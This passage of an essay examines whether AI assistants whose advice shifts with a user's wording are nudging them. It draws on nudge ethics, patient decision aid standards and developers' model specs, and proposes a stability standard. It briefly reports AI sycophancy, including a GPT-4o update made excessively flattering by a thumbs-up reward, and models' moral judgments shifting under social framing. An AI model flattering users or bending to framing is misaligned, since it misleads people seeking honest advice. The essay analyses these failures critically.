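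*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) disputes the premise, arguing that researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that make a significant difference, and that many choices stay the same when they are reworded without changing their meaning. If rewording a choice changes nothing, framing it one way rather than another is not a nudge, let alone an inevitable one. This is a fair objection to the idea that every framing matters, but it does not apply to the assistants in the earlier sections, whose advice did shift.

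A better reply is that the argument shows only that some presentation is inevitable, which does not excuse variation between presentations. An assistant has to present the nurse's choice in some way, but it does not have to answer differently depending on her verb. Similarly, Carolyn must put some dish first, but she does not have to put salad first for children who come in by the left door and cake first for those who come in by the right. Developers can avoid at least part of the variation in an assistant's answers, as the experiment with rewritten odds showed.

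### Reasoning, visibility and resistance

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that a nudge can leave people free and still reduce their autonomy, meaning their control over their own evaluations and deliberation. In passages that Collins (2018) reproduces in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they contrast nudging with rational persuasion. They imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. This could threaten liberty more than a fine for not wearing a seat belt, because a driver who buckles up to avoid the fine has at least made a choice. They accept that shaping people's choices is permissible when it is unavoidable, but also ask whether it distorts a decision more than ordinary circumstances would have.

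An assistant appears to do well by this standard, since it gives the nurse reasons she can weigh, but her wording affects which reasons she gets. If one verb produces three paragraphs about her savings and the other produces three about her manager, she could reason well from either reply and reach opposite conclusions. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, similarly argues that nudging is compatible with reasoning well, and that this lets designers rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends.

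In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Luc Bovens (2008) distinguishes between knowing that someone uses a type of influence and being able to recognise each instance of it. If a government announced that it would splice hidden pictures of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes, viewers would know about the practice but could not spot a particular picture. In the cafeteria, anyone watchful can see that the salad is at the front. Bovens does not insist on a sign explaining why it is there, because nudges "work best in the dark", and he thinks it is enough that a watchful person could unmask each one.

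The influence in inconsistent advice is harder to detect than in the salad example but easier than in the hidden-pictures example. A general warning that answers may depend on wording reveals only the type of influence, so the nurse can't tell from a single reply whether her choice of verb affected it. She could ask both versions of her question several times in new conversations, but that would not reveal the effect of a stored profile. An influence that only a very persistent user could detect hardly meets Bovens's condition.

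Disclosure does have one advantage here. Carolyn may not want to explain her arrangement, because explaining it could stop it from working. A developer has no such reason to hide an accidental bias, because nobody loses anything if the bias disappears once users know about it.

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, asks instead whether people can easily resist. They can if they are able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from going along with it, and if nothing in the situation undermines those abilities. A nurse who has firmly decided to resign will probably notice when an assistant tells her to stay. But the test is whether someone could effortlessly refuse *if she did not want to comply*, so it does not apply to a person who had no relevant preference, goal or belief before the influence. Saghai concludes that such an influence is not a nudge, because it may control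 the person too much.

Many people who ask an assistant "Should I?" are presumably undecided, and even those with a leaning may find the assistant's influence hard to resist. Saghai lists stress, fatigue, anxiety and submission to perceived authority among the things that weaken resistance, and someone asking about a diagnosis at midnight may be subject to all four. He also argues that even an easily resisted nudge may interfere too much in a few choices, including some about reproduction and the end of life, because they matter so much to running one's own life.

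### Content with either answer

Thaler and Sunstein's safeguard is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains that this test is easy to apply when people already have a goal. A GPS device has better route information than the driver, who still chooses the destination. A forgetful heart patient welcomes text messages reminding him to take his pills. The test also works for people who want help with self-control, such as a smoker who is grateful for the grim pictures on the packet.

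The test works less well for Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor advises him to have it and stresses what he could lose by refusing. Thomas agrees and is content. If the doctor had instead advised against the operation and stressed what he could lose by having it, Thomas would have been content with that too. Sunstein accepts that the test can't show which outcome is better. Someone would have to look directly at Thomas's welfare, or find out what well-informed people usually choose in his position.

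Users of an inconsistent assistant may be in much the same position as Thomas. If they are happy with whichever answer they get, their ratings will never show that the answer depended on a verb. It would be more informative to ask them beforehand whether they would accept advice that the opposite wording would have changed. The nurse would presumably refuse, and her refusal would also be her own judgment.

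In the reply that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, the economist Robert Sugden argues that psychology doesn't support the idea of a latent preference, a stable wish beneath a person's shifting choices. If he is right, there may be no true preference about the operation for Thomas's advice to match. But a consistency requirement doesn't depend on finding one, because it compares the recommendations only with each other.

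### The user's own wording, returned as advice

In Carolyn's cafeteria, one person arranges the food and another chooses it. When the nurse asks an assistant for advice about her own decision, her wording influences what it recommends to her. Thaler and Sunstein remark that most people who shape others' choices do so without realising it, and the same is true of the nurse.

Nudges easily influence models. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested eight models with defaults, suggestions and highlighted options, and found them hypersensitive to such nudges. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) preselected a choice in two games and measured how far models deferred to it. They deferred less when the wording gave permission to follow the default and more when it sounded like an instruction. The wording mattered more than which model was answering.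 *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that social framing alone could shift models' moral judgments, sometimes in harmful directions.

If this is a self-nudge, it differs from the one Bovens sees little to object to, in which a dieter rearranges his own fridge and knows what he is doing and why. The nurse did not choose the word "leave" to get a particular answer, and she receives the reply as a second opinion. According to Cato Unbound, an online magazine that has published criticism of nudging, Daniel Kahneman described the basic principle of framing as "passive acceptance of the formulation given". People consult an adviser partly because the adviser might not accept their formulation. An assistant that accepts a frightened patient's formulation repeats her own fear to her as expert caution, and she may then count it as a second reason.

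This describes the gain-loss results better than the yes/no results. If asking "Should I leave?" suggests that the nurse wants to leave, a model that leans towards "no" goes against what she seems to want. Its answer depends on her wording without reflecting her feelings, so a developer can't defend it as sensitivity to the user.

### Whether an accident is better than a plan

Saghai excludes unintended influence most firmly. He defines a nudge as an intentional act, because only other agents can infringe a person's freedom of choice. Accidental features of our surroundings also trigger mental shortcuts, but he calls them "morally and politically irrelevant". Hausman and Welch hold a milder version of this view. They write that deliberately shaping someone's choice still imposes another person's will on them, even when accident would have distorted the choice just as badly.

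On this view, accidental influence is the lesser problem. The assistant's advice to the nurse is not aimed at keeping hospitals staffed, and nobody has betrayed her trust or profited from her mistake. Parmer's worry about designers' ends does not apply either, because nobody intended the bias. If she found out, she might feel unlucky, but she would have less reason to feel used than if someone had steered her deliberately.

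The opposite view starts from the same absence of purpose. A doctor's wording can convey some of her knowledge, as in Gigerenzer's surgery example, and the patient can ask why she chose it. An accidental influence conveys no knowledge, so there is no reason to expect it to favour the better option, and nobody can justify it to the patient. It is also harder to guard against. Shoppers discount a salesperson's claims because they can guess the motive, but an assistant's accidental lean towards "no" has no motive for the user to guess.

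Some philosophers would not excuse the developer for lack of intent. According to Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator intends the victim to make a mistake, but such theories have difficulty accounting for influence mediated by AI. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2021) instead defines manipulation as careless influence. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* adds that the influence must still have the function of affecting people, which excludes pure accidents.

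That condition separates sycophancy from sensitivity to wording. Users rate affirming replies highly, so sycophancy plausibly persists because of its effect on people. It could therefore count as manipulation on the careless-influence view even if no one planned it. Sensitivity to the choice of verb looks more like a side effect, and probably does not count unless someone shows that it also improves ratings.

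Deliberately manipulating someone is worse than influencing them by accident, but accidental influence is harder to justify leaving in place. A benevolent nudge has a purpose that may justify its harm to autonomy, while an accidental bias has no such purpose. Once a developer has measured a bias and could reduce it with acceptable trade-offs, leaving it in place becomes a decision. Saghai holds health promoters responsible for the reasonably predictable effects of their policies, including unintended ones, and it is hard to see why AI companies should be responsible for less.

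### One bias shared by millions

A doctor's odd phrasing affects only her own patients, and another doctor's may push patients the other way. An assistant can repeat the same bias in millions of conversations. Suppose 100 undecided people ask whether to leave their jobs and follow the advice they get, and 60 of them would be better off staying. If an assistant answered by tossing a coin, about 50 would get the right advice. If it told everyone to stay, 60 would, and if it told everyone to leave, 40 would.

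Someone who doesn't know which way a shared bias points should expect it to give suitable advice to about 50 people in 100 on average, the same as the coin. But with a million people, the coin gives suitable advice to very close to 500,000, while the shared bias gives it to either 600,000 or 400,000. The effect of a lean towards "no" also depends on how people phrase the question. If most of them type "Should I leave?", the lean pushes most of them towards staying.

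*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) makes the related argument that arbitrariness in automated decisions is not a moral concern in itself, but becomes one in special circumstances, as when many institutions use the same algorithm. A job applicant whom one employer rejects arbitrarily can apply to another, but that won't help if every employer uses the same algorithm. The parallel with advice is imperfect, since an assistant doesn't exclude anyone and the nurse can ignore it. But she may lose an independent second opinion. If she consults another assistant and it leans the same way, their agreement will look like confirmation.

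Unlike a shared bias, random variation does not push a population in any direction. But a developer can find a shared bias by testing and correct it for everyone at once, which nobody could do for the habits of 100,000 doctors.

### An adviser that corrects the framing

An assistant can also make people less easily swayed by how a choice is presented. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the UK government's "nudge unit", tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 British and American adults (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group answered a series of questions without help. A second could click to consult Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send at least one message, but to a version instructed to ask questions rather than give answers.

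Each scenario came in two versions that should have produced the same answers. The table compares the group that had no help with the group that had to consult the ordinary version.

| Bias | What changed between versions | Gap without AI | Gap with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Whether a club had already paid $300 or $30 for a hotel room when a better room became free | 29 points | 16 points |
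| Outcome bias | Whether a taxi driver's sensible route had happened to make a passenger miss a flight | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Whether a random number, 100 or 50,000, came before an estimate of daily US births | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Decoy | Whether the list of magazine subscriptions included a clearly inferior one | 10 points | 30 points |

The outcome-bias result is the most encouraging. The model read the same story as the participants, including the missed flight, and still helped many of them see that one bad journey is weak evidence about a route. The anchoring result is less impressive, because a model that knows the number of births can just state it. The sunk-cost scenario has a flaw. People who had paid $30 still owed $270 if they kept the hotel, while those who had paid $300 owed nothing more, so part of the gap may reflect a sensible concern about future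 costs.

AI advice strengthened the decoy effect. People chose between a cheap online subscription and an expensive one that added the print edition. Adding a decoy, a print-only option at the expensive price, lowered the share who chose the cheap subscription by 10 percentage points without AI and by 30 with it. BIT's own trials of the chatbot suggest why. Without the decoy, the model could describe the expensive option as a trick and favour the cheap one. With the decoy, it could correctly explain how decoys push people towards the expensive option, and then recommend that option as the logical choice. Its advice thus depended on an irrelevant detail, even when it explained the bias correctly.

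The version that only asked questions did not detectably reduce sunk-cost, outcome or anchoring bias. It did narrow the gap between people's answers to the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem, among those who saw the switch version first. BIT suggests that the questions made people notice the similarity. That is an improvement only if the two acts are alike, which philosophers dispute.

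All these scenarios except the trolley problems are also easier to judge than the nurse's, since the researchers could say in advance which differences should not matter. Dropout is a more serious weakness. Among people who started, 94% of those without AI finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary version and 65% of those who got questions. BIT calculates that under worst-case assumptions about who left, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. When the researchers took the AI away and posed new sunk-cost and decoy problems, they found no significant differences between the groups, so there is no sign that the advice taught people to spot these biases themselves.

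## What patient decision aids are required to do

In the decoy experiment, a chatbot explained a bias correctly and then recommended the option the bias favours. A patient decision aid doesn't recommend an option. It is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options for a medical choice, sets out the benefits and harms of each, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. It can still influence the choice through what it includes and how it presents it, so researchers have written standards for decision aids.

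### How experts chose the criteria

By 2003 there was evidence that decision aids changed what patients did. For example, fewer patients had hysterectomies or operations for slipped discs once they knew about the alternatives to surgery (Stacey and Volk, 2021, *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*). That was welcome if the aid was unbiased, but a slanted aid could presumably have changed choices just as easily. Hundreds of aids were available or in development (Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2013, *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*), and patients had no easy way to tell which ones to trust.

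In September that year, people attending a conference in Swansea, Wales, set up the IPDAS Collaboration to write common standards. Twelve working groups each took one aspect of quality, such as balance or the use of patients' stories, summarised the evidence and proposed criteria. More than 100 researchers, clinicians, patients and policy makers from 14 countries then rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 9, saw how the others had voted, and rated them all again. *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* (2006) reports that this Delphi process began with 80 criteria and produced a final checklist of 74, covering 11 of the 12 aspects. The criteria about patients' stories had median ratings below the required 7, largely because it was unclear whether stories help patients or bias them. The collaboration added these criteria separately, as extra points to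 consider when an aid uses stories.

A list of 74 items is too long for a pass-or-fail test. To set a minimum standard, a later group voted on whether an aid that lacked a given feature would risk harmful bias in the patient's decision. A panel of 11 experts used the votes to pick six qualifying criteria, which a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, and six certification criteria, which guard against bias. Aids about screening tests have four more certification criteria. Raters score each certification criterion from 1 to 4, and an aid needs at least 3 on every one.

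These twelve belong to version 4.0 of the standards. *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, June 2026) revised that version after a vote by 202 people from 26 countries. The table shows what happened to each of the twelve, based on the summary in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025).

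| The aid must... | Type in version 4.0 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. describe the health problem | Qualifying | Same |
| 2. state the decision | Qualifying | Same |
| 3. describe the options | Qualifying | Adds waiting or doing nothing, where relevant |
| 4. give the benefits of each option | Qualifying | Same |
| 5. give the harms of each option | Qualifying | Same |
| 6. describe what living with the consequences is like | Qualifying | An aid may instead ask patients what matters most to them |
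| 7. show benefits and harms in equal detail | Certification | "Balanced manner" replaces equal detail |
| 8. cite its evidence | Certification | Same |
| 9. give its date of production or publication | Certification | Same |
| 10. explain when or how it will be updated | Certification | Same |
| 11. say how uncertain any probabilities are | Certification | Desirable only |
| 12. name who paid for it | Certification | The statement must also be clear |

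Version 5.0 also requires an aid to identify its audience, use the best available evidence and describe how potential users helped develop it. Researchers still score aids with version 4.0, which IPDAS says shaped the existing certification schemes.

The criteria mostly concern how an aid supports a decision and how its developers made it, so an aid could meet all twelve and still contain a wrong figure. They also reflect what experts agreed on, which may differ from what trials have shown to work. For example, the list presumably includes a date because an old leaflet may be out of date, not because anyone found that putting dates on leaflets leads to better choices.

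### What balance requires

Criterion 7 comes closest to a rule against framing effects. It covers type size, order and the way an aid presents statistics. Suppose an aid compares an operation with a course of tablets. If it lists the operation's benefits before its harms, it should do the same for the tablets, in the same size of type. If it reports that 5 in 100 patients have a complication after the operation, it can't just call the tablets' side effects "rare". Version 5.0 adds that it is desirable for the figures for both treatments to cover the same period and have the same denominator, and for any diagrams to use the same scale.

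"Balanced manner" is in one respect a more sensible requirement than "equal detail". An operation may have more harms than a tablet, and a developer who had to describe both at equal length would have to pad one list or cut the other. But balance is harder to check than type size, because only someone who knows the subject can tell whether an aid has left out an important harm.

*Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 40 articles, only 12 of which defined balance. The review combined these definitions into one that requires information to be complete and unbiased in both content and format, and presented so that people can process it without bias. Only ten studies had asked a reasonable number of people whether an aid was balanced, and all ten relied on the opinions of patients or other users, usually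 on a five-point scale. The share who found the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%.

At least 70% of users rated aids that showed the options side by side as balanced, compared with 16% to 57% for the other aids. The layout may not explain the whole gap, because the aids also dealt with different decisions and had different readers. More importantly, the ratings measure only whether an aid seems balanced. A patient can't notice that an aid omits an option she has never heard of, and someone who reads only the survival figures doesn't know how the death figures would have affected her. A stricter check would show half the readers the options in reverse order and compare the two groups' choices.

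Developers also disagree about when balance is the right aim. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an argument that an aid should sometimes counteract a bias patients already have, for example by putting a neglected option first. Others reply that an aid can correct misconceptions in a separate section and keep the comparison itself neutral. This reply is persuasive for choices that depend on the patient's preferences. Where one option has high benefits and low risks, Abhyankar and colleagues suggest that a tool that encourages people to choose it should have another name, such as "health promotion tool".

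Version 5.0 recommends stating probabilities in both positive and negative terms, so an aid would report that 90 of 100 patients are alive after a year and that 10 have died. This prevents a developer from choosing the more flattering figure, although the lung cancer studies showed that presenting both can still favour one treatment. The recommendation is classed only as desirable, so an aid can meet every mandatory criterion while giving survival rates alone.

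### Values, money and dates

Patients who understand the options equally well may still want different things. Value clarification, the part of an aid that helps patients work out what they want, can be as simple as a rating exercise. In *Deciding on the location for receiving parenteral antimicrobial therapy*, Rasmussen, Stacey and colleagues (2025) developed an aid for Danish emergency patients who needed antibiotics through a drip. Patients could stay in hospital, go home with visits from nurses, or go home with a pump. They rated each advantage and disadvantage from zero to five stars, then said which option they preferred.

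The aid met all six qualifying criteria, but patients doubted that their stars would count. One told the researchers, "It is the available resources that decide." They had reason to doubt it, because in 2022 the hospital had admitted 3,978 of the 3,982 emergency patients who needed this treatment. An aid can meet all six criteria and describe three options accurately even when the patient really has only one.

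Another risk is that whoever funds an aid profits from one of the choices. Version 4.0 only requires the aid to name its funder. Volk and colleagues describe a stronger proposal to bar funding from companies that could benefit from a treatment in the aid, but version 5.0 lists avoiding such funding only as desirable. The experiment with two index funds suggests that disclosure alone may protect people very little.

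An aid needs an update policy because it can become misleading even if its text stays the same. Voters on version 5.0 kept the requirement for an update policy but rejected a requirement for an expiry date. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* scored 51 aids on the seven criteria that version 5.0 treats as essential for all aids. Raters found 96% of them balanced, but only 67% had an update policy and 47% met all seven criteria. In an earlier test, reported in *Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support interventions*, Durand, Witt and colleagues found that 25 of 30 existing aids met the qualifying criteria but only three met the certification criteria.

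### What decision aids achieve

Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, published its latest review of decision aids in January 2024. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. It compares the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Certainty |
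|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | High |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | High |

Patients with an aid also felt better informed and clearer about their values. Consultations took a minute and a half longer when the clinician used the aid during the appointment, but did not take longer when the patient had read it beforehand.

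The third row matters most for personal decisions, since knowledge is only useful if it helps people choose what suits them. If 20 in 100 patients under usual care would make an informed choice that matched their values, the ratio implies that 35 in 100 would do so with an aid. This result comes from 21 of the 209 trials. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* explains that certainty is only moderate because few studies measured this outcome.

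This is strong evidence that decision aids help, but it doesn't show which of their required features are responsible. A clear leaflet with uneven type sizes might have improved on usual care nearly as much. The evidence also doesn't apply directly to AI assistants, because the trials didn't test their replies.

### Certification in Washington State

Some governments have given the criteria official force. Norway's health department uses them to review aids for its national website, and Washington is the only US state that certifies aids. Its procedure, set out in the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aid (PDA) certification process*, has been open to developers since April 2016.

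A developer submits the aid with a $3,000 fee, which the state waives if the aid is free to the public. The agency's medical director can send the aid to outside specialists to check the evidence, and an expert panel reviews it. The director then certifies the aid, rejects it, or gives the developer 60 days to fix problems. The Washington State Health Care Authority's *Application for Patient Decision Aid Certification* (2018) goes beyond the twelve criteria by covering whether the authors stand to gain from patients' choices, how much control funders had over the content, and whether the developer tested the aid with patients.

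Certification lasts five years. Developers must tell the agency about any new information that could materially change the aid, and the agency can suspend or withdraw certification. Developers may say that the aid is certified, but not that certification makes it high quality or better than uncertified aids.

Using a certified aid gives clinicians legal protection. Under a 2007 law, the state presumes that a patient who made a shared decision using one gave informed consent. A patient who later disputes this needs "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than most civil cases require. The law can offer this protection because the certified document is the one the patient received.

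### "Should I move my father into a care home?"

Suppose a woman asks an assistant about care for her father, who is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this year. IPDAS covers decisions about where to receive care, and the Cochrane review included people deciding for a relative, so the twelve criteria are a reasonable test of the assistant's answer.

| Criterion | Verdict | What the assistant's answer would need |
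|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem | Can meet | Questions about how he copes with meals, washing, medicines and nights |
| 2. Decision | Needs rewording | A statement of the choice that also covers who has the right to make it |
| 3. Options | Needs rewording | The main types of care, with a reminder to check which are available locally |
| 4. Benefits | Can meet | Benefits of every option, including staying at home with help |
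| 5. Harms | Can meet | Harms of every option, including staying at home with help |
| 6. Experience | Can meet | A picture of daily life in each place, for him and for her |
| 7. Equal detail | Needs rewording | The same topics in the same order for each option; type size hardly matters in a chat |
| 8. Citations | Can meet | Sources that the assistant has looked up and that she can open |
| 9. Date | Needs rewording | The age of the evidence and the model's version, since the date of the reply reveals neither |
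| 10. Update policy | Cannot meet | Nothing the reply contains would be enough, because nobody will revise it |
| 11. Uncertainty | Needs rewording | A plain statement of what nobody knows, since there may be no probabilities to qualify |
| 12. Funding | Cannot meet | A statement from the company, since its model is not a reliable source on its finances |

Five criteria carry over to AI advice, five need rewording and two depend on the company rather than the conversation. Some of these classifications are debatable. For instance, an assistant that answers without looking anything up would fail criterion 8, and a company could partly satisfy criterion 10 by publishing a policy on how it updates its models.

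The rewording of criterion 2 matters most for the father. The woman's question mentions one option and treats the decision as hers, but he may be able to decide for himself. A value exercise that recorded only her priorities could be clear and well organised, but it would record the wrong person's values. The assistant should at least ask her what he wants, bearing in mind that her account of his wishes is secondhand.

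*Development of a decision guide to support the elderly in decision making* (Garvelink, Emond and colleagues, 2016) describes a Quebec project to help elderly people and their families choose between staying at home and moving. The researchers found 14 systematic reviews, which supported help at home but gave too little evidence to compare places to live. Their first draft of the guide met all twelve criteria by using example pros and cons that they could not back with evidence.

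Family carers and health administrators found the draft too long and suggested removing those examples. The researchers agreed, partly because the examples might have created bias, and moved them to a separate document for health professionals. The final guide left space for people to write their own pros and cons. It met eight of the twelve criteria but no longer met all six qualifying ones, so its developers renamed it a "decision guide". When four elderly women tested it, three found it balanced and one thought it leaned towards moving.

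An assistant could avoid giving too long an answer by starting with a short one and adding detail when she asks. But her questions would then determine what it covers. If she asks only about falls, she will learn a great deal about safety and perhaps nothing about loneliness, and the conversation will be incomplete even though every answer was accurate.

She also asked for a recommendation, which a decision aid would not give. The Quebec guide can leave one out because a trained professional goes through it with the family. The woman may have nobody else to ask, and if her father leaves the gas on at night, a balanced list would be a poor response. The rule against recommending suits choices that depend on preferences, so the assistant has to find out whether hers does.

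### Where the comparison breaks down

A reviewer can read a decision aid before any patient sees it, and the findings apply to every copy. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that later ones will be good. Suppose that one reply in 20 to the woman's question leaves out the option of more help at home. A reviewer who reads ten replies has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no omission, and would need to read 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Those 59 replies would test only one wording from one user with one version of the model.

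Balance within each answer also doesn't guarantee consistency between answers. One reply might compare staying at home with moving to a care home on safety and medical help, and another might compare them on independence and familiar surroundings. Both could give the options equal space and matching order, yet the first would probably favour moving and the second staying. The standards have no criterion for this because a decision aid is a fixed document, so everyone reads the same comparison, but any slant that its reviewers miss will also reach every reader.

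An assistant could avoid writing a new comparison by giving people an approved decision aid and helping them through it. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute in Canada keeps a public inventory of aids on many health topics. But some decisions have no aid, and existing aids may not fit. The Quebec researchers found six on where elderly people should receive care, and excluded them all because they served particular groups or failed the minimum criteria. A 2025 version of the Washington State Health Care Authority's list, *Patient decision aids (PDAs)*, included aids for relatives of people with dementia, but they concerned medical treatment.

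Outside medicine, the information the criteria require may not exist. A patient with an infection can choose among a few treatments that researchers have compared. The nurse who dislikes her manager could resign, stay, ask for a transfer, cut her hours or retrain, and no expert panel has agreed that this list is complete. She is also unlikely to find statistics on how nurses in her position fare after resigning.

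The Quebec team started from the Ottawa Personal Decision Guide, a two-page form that needs no statistics or fixed list of options. It takes people through four steps: clarify the decision, explore it, identify what they still need to know or do, and plan what comes next. The nurse could write down her own options, list the pros and cons of each and mark which matter most. The form meets the minimum criteria only once someone has filled in the options, benefits and harms for a particular decision. An assistant could help her do that, but its suggestions would then replace content that a reviewer would normally have checked. Even without an agreed list of options, an evaluator could test whether the assistant suggests a transfer both when she asks about staying and when she asks about leaving.

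## What a stability standard could require

Independent reviewers can check a patient decision aid against published criteria. The closest equivalent for AI assistants is a model spec, a document in which a developer describes how its own models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world now publish model specs but have little independent guidance for writing them.

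### What developers have written

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec contains the rule closest to a stability standard. OpenAI (2025) wrote that, for objective questions, the factual parts of a reply "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". An evaluator could test this rule as written by asking a factual question in many ways and comparing the facts in the replies. But whether the nurse should leave her job is a subjective question. For those, under the same passage, the model may state its interpretation and assumptions and should give a thoughtful rationale. An assistant could give her the same facts about notice periods under both wordings of her question, recommend staying under one and leaving under the other, and still obey the rule on phrasing.

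OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version has a section on memories and past conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not use context merely because it is available, and users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the model may take a particular perspective when someone explicitly asks, but should not infer that wish from what it thinks people want to hear.

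The rule on autonomy is harder to test. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that lets the model raise a point the user could later regret ignoring, but forbids it from treating its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. A reply may look the same whether or not the model has treated its prediction this way. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That would be a serious gap for advice, because wording has the most effect on close calls.

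OpenAI had been blunter in its August 2025 statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It said that ChatGPT should not give an answer when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, but should help the person think by asking questions and weighing pros and cons.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies less on rules, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution asks Claude to avoid flattery and to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. A stability standard instead varies the message while keeping the person's situation fixed.

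| Rule | Could an evaluator test it as written? |
|---|---|
| Facts do not depend on phrasing (OpenAI, October 2025) | Yes, but it does not cover recommendations |
| Do not use context merely because it is available (OpenAI, October 2026) | Yes, once people agree which details are irrelevant |
| Do not guess which view the user wants to hear (OpenAI, October 2026) | Yes, by adding hints about the hoped-for answer |
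| Help users reflect without deciding for them (OpenAI, October 2026) | Only in obvious cases |
| Give no verdict on a high-stakes personal question (OpenAI, August 2025) | Yes, by counting replies that contain one |
| Avoid flattery and protect autonomy (Anthropic, January 2026) | Only after someone lists the behaviour that would count |

A written rule also does not guarantee the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic although the Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company still acknowledges its models do not fully follow the Spec. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, some commitments concern the company's intentions in training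 and its limits on deployment, which nobody can measure from a model's replies.

The level of authority a developer gives a rule also matters. OpenAI assigns a level to each of its rules, and hints in the context or the user's history can override those at the lowest level, "guideline". In 2025, OpenAI placed its advice on asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty at that level. A stability rule would not work there, because the irrelevant context it is meant to guard against could override it.

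### No more variation than chance

A standard for recommendations could start by requiring that an assistant's recommendations differ no more often between equivalent prompts than between repeats of the same prompt. An evaluator can test this without knowing which advice is right, by subtracting the rate of disagreement between repeats from the rate between equivalent prompts.

A pass mark that only required the difference not to be "statistically significant" would reward small tests, which rarely find anything significant. Suppose answers to identical prompts disagree 7% of the time, and an evaluator makes one comparison of each kind for each scenario. With 20 scenarios, a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a true excess of about 13 percentage points. Ruling out an excess of more than 5 points would take about 140 scenarios. The standard should therefore set a maximum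 excess and require the developer to show that the true figure is lower.

A stability standard could limit excess disagreement, which is how often answers differ between two wordings of a question minus how often they differ when the same wording is repeated. Its main weakness is that a developer can pass by making the assistant more erratic. Suppose a model recommends staying 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under the other. Its answers disagree 82% of the time between wordings and 18% of the time when the same wording is repeated, an excess of 64 points. If the developer replaces half of the answers with coin tosses, the model recommends staying 70% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second. The excess falls to 16 points, even though the advice is worse. A separate limit on variation between repeats would block this.

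The requirement is a special case of an idea from the study of algorithmic fairness. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. They wrote this as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system gives person x each possible outcome, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task. An equivalent pair has no relevant differences, so d is zero and the probabilities must match.

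The more general form also covers weak evidence, which the opening equation leaves out. Suppose evaluators agree that the sister's opinion justifies a distance of 0.1, and measure D as the largest difference in the probability of any outcome or group of outcomes. If the assistant tells the nurse to leave 40% of the time without the opinion, it may do so at most 50% of the time when given the opinion.

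Someone still has to choose the 0.1 figure. Dwork and colleagues took the measure of similarity as given, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it and that it should be open to public debate. A panel of career counsellors could do the same for job questions, though they would probably disagree about how much a detail about a sister should matter. The condition also limits only how much the advice may change, so an assistant that ignored a firm job offer would satisfy it. A standard would therefore also need to require that strong evidence change the advice.

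One could object that no human adviser would meet such a standard. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Kahneman and colleagues also reported in the *Harvard Business Review* (2016) that when software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average.

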